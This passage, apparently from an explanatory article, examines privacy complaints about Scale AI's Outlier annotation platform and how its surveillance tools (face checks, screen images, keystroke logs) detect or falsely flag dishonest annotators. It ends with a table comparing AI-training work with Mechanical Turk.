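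Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and requires consent. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the company said it uses such tools to prevent fraud, verify identity, protect confidentiality and ensure accurate pay. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing when Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reviewed the dispute on 3 November.

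The tools differ greatly in how much they could reveal about dishonesty. Sending page details to LinkedIn or TikTok, as noyb alleges Outlier does, would not obviously help expose an impostor. Keystroke records are more useful, at least when workers write out their reasons. Repeated face checks make account trading less convenient, but an owner who receives half the pay has a strong incentive to keep passing them.

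On some projects Outlier also records the worker's screen. Popular AI describes an August 2026 notice under which the tool takes an image about once a minute, and workers who refuse can't do paid sessions on those projects. A chatbot visible for 20 seconds has about a one in three chance of appearing in an image, so over ten such uses the chance that it appears at least once is about 98 per cent. The images wouldn't show a chatbot that an annotator consults on a phone.

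Taking so many images also increases the risk of a false accusation. An annotator working 29 hours a week would appear in about 1,740 images. If automated software wrongly flagged one image in 10,000, it would flag about 16 per cent of honest annotators every week. Under the notice, automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, and in severe cases one image may be enough.

Scale relies on its legitimate interests, not workers' consent, as its legal basis for screen monitoring, although its public reply emphasizes consent. The law weighs those interests against workers' rights. A ruling against repeated face checks or screen images could remove some of the main advantages that vendors have over a Mechanical Turk requester, but one against advertising trackers would barely affect the fight against fraud.

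### Which features matter?

In the table, a feature strengthens the comparison if it makes findings from Mechanical Turk more likely to hold for annotators. A feature weakens the comparison if it means the findings hold only in part, and reverses the comparison if it suggests the opposite result.

| Feature of paid AI training | Likelihood of dishonesty | Ease of detection | Comparison with Mechanical Turk |
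|---|---|---|---|
| Access to work depends on applicants' own claims | Higher | No easier without outside proof | Strengthens |
| Pay depends on the worker's country | Higher | Hard if the account's owner cooperates | Strengthens |
| Much larger payments | Unknown at these amounts | No direct effect | Unclear |
| Work lasts for months | Lower if the job seems secure | Easier for carelessness, but not for careful impostors | Reverses for carelessness |
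| Claims about licensed professions | Lower if the vendor checks | Easier | Weakens |
| Honest people work outside their field | No lie needed | Harder to tell from imposture | Weakens |
| Vendors and subcontractors stand between developer and worker | Higher, including among vendors' staff | Harder for the developer | Weakens |
| Short time limits and unclear standards | Probably more careless work, but unmeasured | Harder to tell pressure from bad faith | Weakens |
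| Confidential projects | Unknown | Easier to keep gold questions secret | Weakens |
| Face checks and screen images | Lower | Easier, within the limits of privacy law | Reverses for some chatbot use, weakens for account trading |
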